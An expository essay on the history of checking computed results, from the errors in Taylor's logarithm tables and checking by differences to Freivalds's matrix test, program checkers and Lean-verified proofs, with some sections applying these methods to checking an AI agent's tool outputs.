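Separate calculation caught slips very well. The best example is the comparison with the French manuscript that found 19 errors in Taylor's tables of 1792. The physicist Thomas Young, who managed the *Nautical Almanac* from 1818, directed the comparison. The manuscript had passed to the library of the astronomer Delambre, and Babbage bought it when Delambre's books were sold.

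Lardner looked for the cause of each error. In one case, a printer had set a 9 upside down, so it read as a 6. The other eighteen were mistakes in carrying, the step in addition where a column comes to ten or more and the extra ten passes to the next column as a 1.

Six of the eighteen are in consecutive entries, the logarithms of the sines from 25°5′4″ to 25°5′9″. Their last four figures are:

| Angle | Taylor | Correct |
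|---|---|---|
| 25°5′4″ | 3173 | 3183 |
| 25°5′5″ | 3218 | 3228 |
| 25°5′6″ | 3263 | 3273 |
| 25°5′7″ | 3308 | 3318 |
| 25°5′8″ | 3353 | 3363 |
| 25°5′9″ | 3398 | 3408 |

Each entry in both columns is 45 more than the one before. The entry for 25°5′3″ should therefore end in 3138, and adding 45 gives the next entry. The last digits, 8 + 5, make 13, so the computer writes 3 and carries 1. The digits to their left, with the carried 1, make 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. A computer who forgets the 1 writes 7 and gets 3173, as in Taylor. The next five additions were correct, but each began from a number already ten too small.

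The run stops just before 25°5′10″. Another slip, at 4°23′38″, also spoiled the next entry, and that run stops just before 4°23′40″. Both runs stop just before a multiple of ten seconds, which suggests that Taylor's computers started from ready-made values ten seconds apart and filled in the nine between them by addition. If so, one more addition at the end of each run would have exposed the slip. In the run before 25°5′10″, that addition takes the final digits from 3398 to 3443, but the value for 25°5′10″ should end in 3453.

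Lardner attributed the eighteen errors to twelve slips, of which six were forgotten carries and six were unnecessary ones. Two of the twelve were probably a single slip. For 23°48′19″, Taylor's log tangent ends in 6087 instead of 5987, and his log cotangent in 3913 instead of 4013. In tables of this kind, the two logarithms must add up to 20, so their last four digits must add up to 10,000. Both the correct pair and the false pair do. Someone probably calculated one logarithm wrongly and then subtracted it from 20 to get the other.

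Adding tangents to cotangents would not have revealed the errors at this angle. The same test would have caught six of the other errors, where only one of the two values was wrong. The French manuscript revealed all of them, including the pair at this angle, because the person who calculated it had not started from Taylor's mistaken figure.

Forgetting a carry is a momentary lapse, so two people are unlikely to do it at the same place. Taylor's 19 errors are spread over 648,000 entries. If the French manuscript also had 19 errors at random places, and two errors at the same place were identical one time in ten, the chance that the comparison missed at least one shared error would be about 1 in 18,000.

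That estimate covers only errors the two calculators made separately. Lardner was certain they had worked independently, and the history of the two projects supports him. But they could have taken some starting values from the same older book. If both began from the same false value at a multiple of ten seconds, their tables would have agreed there, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

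### What nine readings did for Babbage's logarithms

The nine readings of Babbage's table of 1827 tested repeated comparison about as thoroughly as anyone could afford. Campbell-Kelly reproduces Babbage's own description of them, and Lardner gives the numbers of errors found at the later stages:

| Stage | Tables used for comparison | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First proofs, three readings | Callet (a corrected copy), Hutton, Vega | Not reported |
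| Corrected proofs, two readings | Vega to 100,000 and Callet for the last 8,000; Briggs for the first 20,000 | 32 |
| Proofs from the metal plates, four readings | Vega to 47,500; Gardiner; Taylor; Taylor again with new readers | 8 |

The first three readings missed at least 40 errors, unless the printer introduced some of them while correcting others. The misses were mostly lapses of attention, and further readings helped. Forty errors in 108,000 entries is one in 2,700, so a tired reader could easily miss them. According to Campbell-Kelly, the last eight turned up so late that the first edition had to print them as a list of corrections. Lardner says that Babbage corrected them in the plates, but he may have done so later, since the 1831 edition incorporated the corrections.

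The two serious errors and 450 last-figure errors found a century later, all above 100,000, show the limit of this method. The 450 errors fall among 8,000 entries, so about one entry in eighteen was wrong. The printer had set the type from Callet's table, which is also the only source Babbage names for checking this range, so the readings there could catch only new misprints.

Before printing, Babbage had Callet's rounding compared with Vega's ten-figure logarithms, which gave better protection against errors in the logarithms of numbers below 100,000. The comparison could go no further because Vega's table, like Vlacq's, ended at 100,000.

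Campbell-Kelly blames the proof-reading, and in October 1826 Colby admitted to having skimped it, particularly in the latter part of the work. Hurried reading could explain the two serious errors, if they were new misprints. It explains the other 450 less convincingly, since they probably came from Callet, who was careless about final digits.

Prony's manuscript was a better source. It gave logarithms to fourteen places for numbers up to 200,000, and his staff had calculated them afresh. Babbage planned to visit Paris in the summer of 1826 and check doubtful logarithms against it. But a logarithm counted as doubtful only when two of the printed tables gave different values. For numbers above 100,000 Babbage had only Callet's table, so he had little reason to doubt any entry, however many were wrong. One in eighteen of these entries was wrong, so checking a random sample of 100 against the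 manuscript would have found five or six errors on average.

Babbage could also have checked half of the range without leaving London. Every even number between 100,000 and 108,000 is twice a number between 50,000 and 54,000, and Vega's table gives the logarithms of those smaller numbers to ten figures. Adding the logarithm of 2 to Vega's value gives the logarithm of the larger number, nearly always accurately enough to determine the seventh figure. Babbage would have needed one addition for each of 4,000 entries, and if the errors were spread evenly, he would have found about 225 of the 450.

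## 1820s to 1950: finding errors by taking differences

Differencing checks a table without the second set of figures needed for comparing tables or calculating everything twice. The checker subtracts each entry from the next, does the same with the results, and repeats until the remaining numbers are so regular that an isolated error stands out. Babbage designed a machine around the same arithmetic but seems to have hardly used differencing as a check. By the 1940s, professional table makers used it routinely for this purpose.

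### How an error shows itself

Lardner explains differences with the fourth powers of the numbers from 1 to 13. For the first five, the work looks like this:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Fourth powers | 1, 16, 81, 256, 625 |
| First differences | 15, 65, 175, 369 |
| Second differences | 50, 110, 194 |
| Third differences | 60, 84 |
| Fourth difference | 24 |

The 13 entries give nine fourth differences, all equal to 24, because each round of subtraction lowers the highest power by one. The first round gives (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴ = 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1, which contains no fourth power. The second round removes the cubes, the third removes the squares, and the fourth leaves only the constant 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

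Now suppose that a printer sets 7⁴ as 2410 instead of 2401. The fourth differences become:

24, 24, 33, −12, 78, −12, 33, 24, 24

Following the error by itself, as a quantity e in a column of zeros, shows where these numbers come from:

| Step | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| Entries | 0, 0, 0, 0, e, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First differences | 0, 0, 0, e, −e, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second differences | 0, 0, e, −2e, e, 0, 0 |
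| Third differences | 0, e, −3e, 3e, −e, 0 |
| Fourth differences | e, −4e, 6e, −4e, e |

The five disturbed values differ from 24 by 9, −36, 54, −36 and 9, which is 9 times the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1. The middle value gives the size of the error, since 54 ÷ 6 = 9. It also shows where the error is. The 78 is the fifth of the fourth differences, so it comes from entries 5 to 9, and the wrong entry is the middle one, the seventh. The checker can then subtract 9 from 2410 to restore 2401 without working out 7⁴.

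### The limit set by rounding

The differences of logarithms never become constant, but over a short stretch of a table the higher ones become very small. *Checking by Differences—I* (Miller, 1950) gives an example from five-figure logarithms, with log 19 entered as 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. Three of the fifth differences near the error are −180, 182 and −89. An isolated error disturbs fifth differences in the pattern 1, −5, 10, −10, 5, −1, so these three should be in the ratio 10, −10, 5. Their sizes add up to 451, and dividing by 10 + 10 + 5 gives 18.04, so the entry is 18 units too low in its last place.

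The ratio is only approximate because every entry has been rounded, and rounding also sets a limit to what the method can find. A correctly rounded entry may be off by half a unit. In the worst case the rounding errors of five neighbouring entries alternate between +½ and −½, and their effects on the fourth difference all add up:

½ × (1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1) = 8

Where the true fourth differences are negligible, then, a value of 9 or more proves there is an error. An isolated misprint of 3 units changes the fourth difference centred on it by 18. Rounding can reduce that to no lower than 10, so the check always catches the misprint. A misprint of 2 units changes the difference by 12, which rounding can reduce to 4, a value that a checker would not notice.

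Such bad luck with rounding is rare, so checkers could use a stricter limit. Leslie Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer who had examined many tables, looked more closely at any fourth difference above 6. By Miller's figures, rounding alone produces a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Someone making a new table could settle these doubtful cases from the extra decimals in the working, but a reader with only the printed page had to recalculate the entry, which could be too much work for a long table of a difficult function.

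### Why higher differences do not keep helping

If fourth differences multiply an error by 6, and twelfth differences multiply it by 924, it might seem best to keep subtracting. But rounding errors grow too, and slightly faster. Miller worked out the largest error that can escape at each stage, in units of the last place and measured from the exact value:

| Order of difference | Most that rounding can contribute | Multiplier of the wrong entry | Largest error that can escape |
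|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4th | 8 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 6th | 32 | 20 | 2.70 |
| 8th | 128 | 70 | 3.16 |
| 10th | 512 | 252 | 3.56 |
| 12th | 2,048 | 924 | 3.93 |

Every two further rounds of subtraction multiply the largest possible rounding effect by exactly four. The multiplier of the wrong entry grows more slowly, by a factor of three, then 3.3, then 3.5, and always by less than four. For differences of order 2k, the largest error that can escape detection is 4ᵏ/C − ½, where C is the multiplier in the third column.

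Second differences would therefore be the best place to look if the function's own second differences were negligible. In Miller's table of the logarithms of 10 to 30, they run from −360 to −52, so an error of a few units would be hard to see. The fourth differences in the same table are never larger than 12. Miller advises taking differences until their signs no longer follow a regular pattern, which means that rounding now affects them more than the function does, and then looking for any that are too large.

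Some tables never reach that point. The first cotangents in the *Opus Palatinum* are roughly 20,626 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and even their tenth differences start at about 1,900. A checker would need entries much closer together to find errors there by taking differences.

### What differencing would have found in the old tables

Differencing would have exposed all six of the errors that Babbage traced to Vlacq, without any second table, if someone had tried it on Vlacq's own ten-figure logarithms. It would have worked much less well on the seven-figure tables that later editors made from them:

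| Number | Error in Vlacq, in units of the tenth decimal | Fourth difference in Vlacq, approximately | Fourth difference in the seven-figure tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24626 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 9 |
| 38962 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2 |
| 57628 | 400 | 4,000 | 7 |
| 57629 | −400 | −4,000 | −6 |
| 63747 | −100 | −600 | −3 |
| 67951 | −100 | −600 | −3 |

In the seven-figure tables, the 9 proves an error at 24626. The 7 at 57628 exceeds Comrie's limit, so a careful checker would have recalculated. The three errors at 38962, 63747 and 67951 look like ordinary rounding. When the editors dropped three decimals, they also removed most of the evidence of the errors.

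Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, finds that Babbage and his contemporaries were "strangely unfamiliar" with the use of differences as a check, at least beyond first differences. They assumed that finding errors meant repeating the calculation or comparing the table with an independent one. Wilkes, a computer pioneer who joined the British Association's committee on mathematical tables in 1938, notes that differencing could have found every error that the French manuscript revealed in Taylor's tables. His senior colleagues on the committee would often have suspected an error just by running down the column and subtracting in their heads.

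The figures support Wilkes. The smallest of Taylor's 19 errors is 3 units, just large enough to be certain to show up in the differences. Differencing would also have caught the false tangent and cotangent at 23°48′19″, because each is out of line with its neighbours even though the two add up correctly.

### Errors that leave the differences smooth

The six successive sines in Taylor, each 10 units too low because of one forgotten carry, are harder to interpret. Going down the column, the first differences are 45, then 35 on entering the false run, then 45 five times, then 55 on leaving it. Apart from small rounding effects, the fourth differences around the run are:

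−10, 30, −30, 10, 0, 0, 10, −30, 30, −10

The two zeros belong to the entries for 25°5′6″ and 25°5′7″. Both entries are wrong, but the two entries on either side of each are wrong by the same amount, so subtraction cancels the error. In a false run of 600 entries, 596 would have undisturbed fourth differences, and a checker who differenced only a page from the middle would find nothing. Even at an edge, the differences show a step but not which side of it is correct.

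Taking differences may not reveal an error that grows slowly. *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943), a list of corrections in an American journal, describes a conversion table in Earle Buckingham's *Manual of Gear Design* of 1935. The table gives angles in radians for every hundredth of a degree up to 45°. One degree is 0.0174532925 radians, but the table maker used 0.01745329. The error therefore grew by about 0.0025 of a unit in the eighth decimal place with each entry, far too little to affect the differences. By 18° it had reached just over 4½ units, and the table maker noticed that the value disagreed with π/10, the exact value.

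Without looking for the cause, the table maker raised the entries from 17.97° to 18.00° by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, which spread the jump over four steps and kept the differences regular. Raising only the entry for 18° and those after it by 4 units would have produced second differences of about 4 and −4, and rounding can account for no more than 2. The additions then continued with the same shortened constant, and by 45° the table was wrong by more than 7 units. Differencing would not have revealed the error on any page, but comparing the last entry with π/4 shows it immediately.

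Fourth differences cannot reveal an error that is constant, grows steadily, or follows a quadratic or cubic curve down the table. A wrong formula can also produce a smooth table. For example, a table of cubes printed under the heading "fourth powers" would have fourth differences of zero.

### Babbage's engine: the same arithmetic in reverse

In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two people had calculated separately. Dismayed by how often the results disagreed, Babbage said, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam" (quoted in Swade). He then designed the difference engine, which calculated a table from its differences, as Prony's human computers had done on paper.

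For the fourth powers, the operator sets five rows of numbered dials to 1, 15, 50, 60 and 24. The machine adds each number to the one before it, giving 16, 65, 110, 84 and 24, so the first row now shows 2⁴. Repeating the additions gives 81, then 256. In Lardner's description, a dial that passes from 9 to 0 releases a catch, and a moment later a lever pushes the next dial forward by one. The machine therefore does the carrying, which Taylor's computers had often got wrong. Other parts push a slightly misplaced wheel back into position and lock the whole machine if the fault is larger, so that it will "calculate rightly, or not at all". Steel punches stamp the results into a copper plate, so nobody has to set type.

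None of this protected the user from a wrong starting number. If the operator set the last row to 25 instead of 24, the machine would print the first four powers correctly, then 626 instead of 625 for 5⁴, and eventually 29,056 instead of 28,561 for 13⁴. Every addition would be correct, and the fourth differences of the false table would all be 25.

The engine also could not take the differences of an existing table, so it could not help find errors already in print. The British government spent £17,000 on it and in 1842 refused to spend more. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a father and son in Sweden, later built two working engines on the same principle, one of which calculated a volume of life tables published in 1864. Wilkes notes that both engines soon fell out of use. They performed only the last stage of making a table, so someone still had to choose the formulas and calculate the starting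 numbers.

### Comrie and the bookkeeping machine

When Comrie came to the Nautical Almanac Office in the mid-1920s, it still relied on worn logarithm tables and "retired Cornish clergymen with long white beards", according to a description quoted in Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie*. Comrie preferred machines that anyone could buy. According to Kidwell's *Mathematical Treasure*, the National Cash Register Company of Dayton, Ohio, began making a bookkeeping machine in 1929 that was suitable. *Mechanical Aids to Computation* (1943) describes it as very similar to the machine Babbage had planned.

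The bookkeeping machine had six registers and, unlike Babbage's engine, could take the differences of an existing table as well as build a table from differences. To difference a table, the operator typed in an entry and pressed a key seven times. The machine printed the entry, its differences up to the fifth, and then the entry again. Wilkes explains that the machine rebuilt this last number from the printed differences, so a mismatch would reveal a fault in the machine's own arithmetic. A mistyped entry would still match, but it would disturb the differences like any other error in the table.

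To make a table, Comrie's staff calculated accurate values at wide intervals and used the machine to fill the gaps by addition. Each time the machine reached the next of these values, the operator could compare its result with the one the staff had calculated. This check protected the work against wrong starting numbers, which would have spoiled a table from Babbage's engine. *Scientific Computing in Great Britain* (1946) counted fifteen of the machines in British research establishments.

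Punched-card equipment made differencing faster. In IBM's *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950), Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes putting each entry of a calculated table on its own card and obtaining about 1,500 differences an hour. In a sample of his results, five successive second differences are 12, 101, −168, 101 and 13, where all should be about 12. The deviations are close to the pattern 1, −2, 1 multiplied by 89, so the middle entry was about 89 units too high. At Verzuh's speed, differencing a table as long as Taylor's, with 648,000 entries, would have taken 432 hours, not counting the time needed to punch the cards.

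Errors could still enter a book after its figures passed this check. At the same meeting, the mathematician Milton Abramowitz reported that a typewriter driven by the cards had made one mistake in 35,000 ten-digit numbers. The astronomer Wallace Eckert suggested punching the published figures back onto cards, which would be a fairly cheap way to proofread the pages that readers received.

### Errata lists in the 1940s

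Readers also got a regular place to report errors. The National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943) began quarterly publication in January 1943, with Comrie assisting the editors. From the first issue, it had an errata section, whose headings included Briggs and Comrie himself. Subscribers could correct their copies of the tables without waiting for a new edition.

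The tone of the errata lists shows how normal differencing had become. The 1943 *Errata* found five wrong cotangents in Buckingham's gear manual that second differences would have exposed, including one with 099 in place of 029. The book already printed the first differences, so the check required only one more round of subtraction. The reviewer saw no excuse for neglecting this "simple and elementary table-maker's precaution".

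The same list also contains errors that differencing would mostly have missed. Charles Smiley reported on the sixth edition (1942) of J. Y. Dreisonstok's tables for sailors and aviators. Staff at the Ladd Observatory had recalculated two columns of the tables with punched cards and found 2,892 errors. About 93% of these were of a single unit in the last place, too small to stand out from the rounding errors, so finding them took a full recalculation. These small errors mattered little to a navigator. The largest errors, of 20 units or more, could in theory put a position out by 4.4 nautical miles, though Smiley thought this unlikely in ordinary use.

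Errata lists needed checking too. The section *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1945) opened with Comrie's corrections to Jahnke and Emde's *Tables of Functions*, and the journal printed a correction to that section about forty pages later.

### Which tool returns an agent could check this way

Differencing requires many neighbouring values, normally at equal intervals, and a reason to expect them to change smoothly. Some of the tools that AI agents use return such data, such as hourly temperature records, which have measurement noise in place of rounding errors. If the temperature itself changes smoothly and each reading can be off by half a degree, noise alone can produce fourth differences of up to 8 degrees, but an additional error of 3 degrees in a single reading will produce a larger one.

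Prices are harder to check because a sudden jump can be genuine. One mistyped price in a daily series produces the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 in the fourth differences. A lasting fall produces −1, 3, −3, 1, the pattern at the start of Taylor's false run. An agent can tell these apart once it has the prices for the following days. But agents often need the latest price, which has neighbours on only one side. An error there enters a single fourth difference, multiplied by 1 instead of 6. With the same allowance for noise as in a rounded table, the error would have to exceed 16 units before the agent could be certain of it.

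A list of postage rates by weight may rise in regular steps, so an agent could check it for errors by taking differences. This wouldn't work on a catalogue of unrelated products, even one with thousands of prices, because the prices follow no regular pattern. It also wouldn't work on a search result that gives one date or a sub-agent's summary that gives one total, because there is nothing to subtract.

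An agent with a tool that calculates a function can request neighbouring values to check a result. For example, to check the false entry of 1.813913 for log 65, it can request the logarithms of 63, 64, 66 and 67. Ten subtractions then give a fourth difference of 5,998 in units of the last decimal, whereas correct values would keep it within 8. At least one of the five values must therefore be wrong, but this difference doesn't show which. To locate the error, the agent needs the whole pattern of differences, which takes nine values.

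However, if the tool has returned natural logarithms instead of common ones, all nine values will lie on a smooth curve and the agent will find nothing wrong. Requesting log 10, which should be exactly 1, would then be more useful than requesting any number of neighbouring values.

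## 1977 to 2026: checking an answer for less than it costs to compute

Differencing needs a column of neighbouring values, but an agent often has only one answer. For some calculations, checking that answer takes much less work than repeating the calculation. The best-known such check is an old rule of school arithmetic. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found stronger checks and proved how often they fail.

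### Casting out nines

To check a multiplication by casting out nines, a person adds up the digits of each number, then the digits of the result, until one digit is left. For 847 × 326 = 276,122, the steps are:

| Number | Sum of digits | Final digit |
|---|---|---|
| 847 | 19, then 10 | 1 |
| 326 | 11 | 2 |
| 276,122 | 20 | 2 |

Since 1 × 2 = 2, the answer passes. The test works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of nine, so a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by nine.

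The same test works for addition, and it would have caught the forgotten carry in Taylor's sines, where someone added 45 to 3138 and got 3173. The digits of 3138 reduce to 6, and those of 45 reduce to 9, which counts as zero, so the sum should reduce to 6. The correct sum, 3183, does, but 3173 reduces to 5.

The test misses swapped digits. If someone copies 276,122 as 276,212, the digits still add up to 20, and the two numbers differ by 90, a multiple of nine. Swapping any two neighbouring digits *a* and *b* turns 10*a* + *b* into 10*b* + *a*, and the difference, 9(*a* − *b*), is always a multiple of nine. The test also misses a 0 written for a 9 and about one in nine random errors.

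People often swap digits when they type numbers. Fenwick (2006), in *Checksums and error control*, explains that a test can catch this only if it treats digits differently according to their position. In a ten-digit ISBN, which identifies a book, the digits are multiplied by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the results must add up to a multiple of 11. The last digit can be an X, which stands for 10. Swapping two neighbouring digits that differ changes the total by the difference between them, which is at most 10, so the total is no longer a multiple of 11. The test can catch errors in copying an ISBN, but not a correctly copied ISBN that belongs to the wrong book.

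### Freivalds's test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, A and B, a computer takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them number by number, and adds the results. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, each of the product's *n*² entries takes *n* multiplications, for a total of *n*³.

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to test whether a matrix C is the product AB, without multiplying one matrix by another. The user tosses a coin *n* times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, and then multiplies A by the result to get A(B*r*). The user compares this with C*r*. If C is correct, the two always match.

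Suppose that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A tool returns 34 in place of 43, a swap that casting out nines would miss. There are four possible lists:

| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | No |
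| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 34) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 84) | Yes |

The wrong entry is in the first column, so it affects C*r* only when *r* begins with a 1, which happens half the time.

In their lecture notes *CSE525*, Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove that a trial misses a wrong product at most half the time, however many entries are wrong. Suppose one entry is wrong by *d*, and the user has tossed every coin except the one for that entry's column. Any other errors in the same row then add up to a fixed amount *s*. If the last coin gives 0, the two results differ in that row by *s*, and if it gives 1, by *s* + *d*. Because *d* is not zero, these differences cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely outcomes exposes the error.

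Each new trial uses new coin tosses, so the chance of missing the error at least halves every time. After twenty trials it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Drawing the numbers in *r* from a wider range reduces the number of trials needed. With whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, at most one of the 1,024 possible values can leave the error undetected, so two trials give the same bound as twenty coin-toss trials.

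For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the costs compare as follows, counting three million multiplications for each trial:

| Method | Multiplications | Chance of missing a single wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the product again in the ordinary way | 1,000 million | None, if the second calculation is right |
| Recalculating 60,000 entries chosen at random | 60 million | 94% |
| Twenty trials with zeros and ones | 60 million | Less than 1 in a million |
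| Two trials with numbers from 0 to 1,023 | 6 million | Less than 1 in a million |

Recalculating random entries does badly because each one tests only itself, whereas every entry of C can affect C*r*.

With whole numbers, Freivalds's test never rejects a correct C. With rounded decimals, A(B*r*) and C*r* can differ slightly even when C is right, so the user has to allow a small difference, and errors smaller than that can go undetected. The user must also choose *r* after the tool has returned C. If the tool had access to *r* = (0, 1) beforehand, it could return any values in the first column and still pass.

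In *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2024), Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues describe a situation much like an agent's. Alice has a weak computer, so she sends two large *n* × *n* matrices to Bob, who returns their product over an unreliable line. With Freivalds's test, she can check the result in about *n*² steps. How much work this saves her depends on the fastest possible way to multiply matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 steps, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, in which case multiplying would eventually take hardly more steps than checking.

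*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the limit is exactly 9/4. For large enough matrices, Freivalds's test therefore needs less computation than any method of computing the product, including methods nobody has found yet. The guaranteed advantage grows slowly, roughly as the fourth root of *n*, which is only about 5.6 for *n* = 1,000. The saving in the table is much larger because it is measured against the ordinary method.

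### Checking a program nobody trusts

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a general theory. Their checker tests a program's answer to one question, and may run the program on other questions to do so. If the program is always right, the checker must accept the answer. If this answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If this answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other questions, the checker may accept or reject it.

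One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the numbering of their points. The program can support an answer of "same" by listing which point matches which. To check an answer of "different", which comes with no such list, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random, and has the program compare the result with the first network.

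If the networks are different, a correct program will answer "same" exactly when the coin picked the first one. If they are the same, the renumbered copy doesn't reveal which one the coin picked, so each answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the toss. After twenty tosses, a false "different" has less than one chance in a million of going undetected.

Running the same program twice is a poor check because it can reveal a temporary hardware fault but not a mistake in the program. A second program may not help either. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that the second programmer may well have made the same mistake, as the two people who calculated χ Cephei did. The theory therefore requires a checker to do its own part of the work faster than any program could compute the answer. Such a checker cannot simply repeat the calculation, so it is less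 likely to repeat the mistake.

### Recovering the right answer from a faulty program

A checker can reject a wrong answer, but the user then needs a fallback. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions the faulty program itself can provide one. The simplest are linear functions, for which f(*x* + *y*) = f(*x*) + f(*y*). It follows that

f(*x*) = f(*x* + *r*) − f(*r*)

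for any number *r*. If the program is wrong at *x*, the user can choose *r* at random and run it at two other places instead.

Suppose a program multiplies numbers from 0 to 9,999 by 65 and keeps the last four digits. It is right for almost every number, but for 81 it returns 5277 instead of 5265. To check that answer, the user picks 4170 at random and adds 81 to get 4251. The program returns 6315 for 4251 and 1050 for 4170, and the difference is 5265, the correct answer for 81. Because sums above 9,999 start again from 0, adding 81 to a random number gives a number that is just as random, so neither number is especially likely to be one the program gets wrong.

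The method assumes that the program is wrong on only a small share of inputs. Warmbrand gives the example of a program that is wrong on one input in five. Each attempt uses two of the program's answers, so at most two attempts in five include a wrong answer. At least three in five give the right result, so the user repeats the process and takes the most common result. If the program were wrong on one input in four, the right result would no longer be guaranteed a majority.

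The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the error rate. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, nine attempts are enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million. If it is wrong on 20% of inputs, reaching the same level can take more than 500 attempts. A fault confined to rare inputs, like the division fault in Intel's Pentium chip, easily meets the assumption.

A program can make the same mistake everywhere. If it multiplies by 66 instead of 65, it is still linear, so every attempt will agree on the same wrong answer. The user therefore has to test the program before relying on it. One test adds the program's answers for two random numbers and compares the total with its answer for their sum. The program that multiplies by 66 passes this test. Another test checks whether its answers for a random number and the next one up differ by 65. The program fails this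 test every time because its answers differ by 66.

Warmbrand gives settings for a related task, multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after a division. With these settings, a user would need about 53,500 calls to test the program and another 664 for every corrected answer to hold the risk of failure to one in a million at each stage. In the theory, this counts as efficient because the work stays within a fixed multiple of the program's own running time. That many calls may be acceptable for a function that runs in a millionth of a second, but hardly for a tool that charges for each one.

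### Answers that come with a certificate

Whoever produces an answer can sometimes supply what computer scientists call a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. If a tool reports that 1,000,009 is not prime, the user could check by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would find a factor at the 62nd prime. If the tool also returns the factors 293 and 3413, the user can check by multiplying them. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can be impractical, but multiplying them is still easy.

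A certificate supports only the claim it was made for. The multiplication shows that 1,000,009 has these two factors, but not that the factors are prime. A short certificate can also prove some claims that something does not exist. To show that 65 and 81 have no common factor above 1, a tool can return the equation 5 × 65 − 4 × 81 = 1. Any number that divides both 65 and 81 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 1.

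A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if it is written so that a computer can check every step. Lean is a program that does this. A recent example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in connection with quantum computing. It concerns formulas whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1, such as:

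0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a variable is the change in the formula's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Here *x*₄ has an influence of 0.25, and no other variable has more than 0.02. The conjecture is that every such formula has a variable whose influence is at least some minimum, which depends on how much the formula's value varies and on the largest number of variables it multiplies together, but not on the total number of variables. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

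Anyone can test the formula above by trying all 16 inputs, but only a proof can cover every formula. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), the company's AI system found such a proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

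When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. His earlier post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew a proof of the same conjecture after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one step. Readers can overlook a gap in a proof written for people, but Lean would not have accepted that step without a complete argument for it.

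### What a reader of a checked proof still has to trust

Someone who relies on Lean still has to trust its core program, the computer it runs on, and the axioms (the basic assumptions from which its proofs start). These are the same for thousands of proofs, so many people have reason to examine them. The statement being proved is different each time, and Lean cannot check whether it means what its author intended.

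A small mistake in a definition can change that meaning. Lean's natural numbers, for example, include no negative numbers, and 3 − 5 is defined as 0. An author who forgets this may prove something other than the intended theorem. In the Aaronson–Ambainis case, if someone had defined influence by the largest change in the formula's value instead of the average, the theorem would be weaker, but Lean would still accept a proof of it under the original theorem's name.

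A person therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. It also mentions a check by Jim Halverson, but Aaronson names Halverson as one of the project's two leaders, so this was not an outside check.

The proof about matrix multiplication shows how a formal statement can differ from the written one. Maier explains that OpenAI put the formal statement in a short, readable file. A tool called Comparator can then check that the Lean proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The statement in the file covers calculations that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The theorem in the 111-page paper also allows division, and gives a minimum number of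 operations for every size of matrix.

The difference hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division does not change it for most kinds of numbers. But a reader who wants the exact minimum for a particular size has to rely on the paper, because the Lean proof does not cover it. Readers can find this out from the short file instead of checking 111 pages, which is the main work a proof checker saves them.

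### Answers with no cheap check

An agent can use some of these checks on ordinary tool returns, but most of them leave something open:

| Tool return | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to an equation | Put it back into the equation | Whether there are other solutions |
| A list sorted by date | Compare each date with the next | Whether the tool dropped an item |
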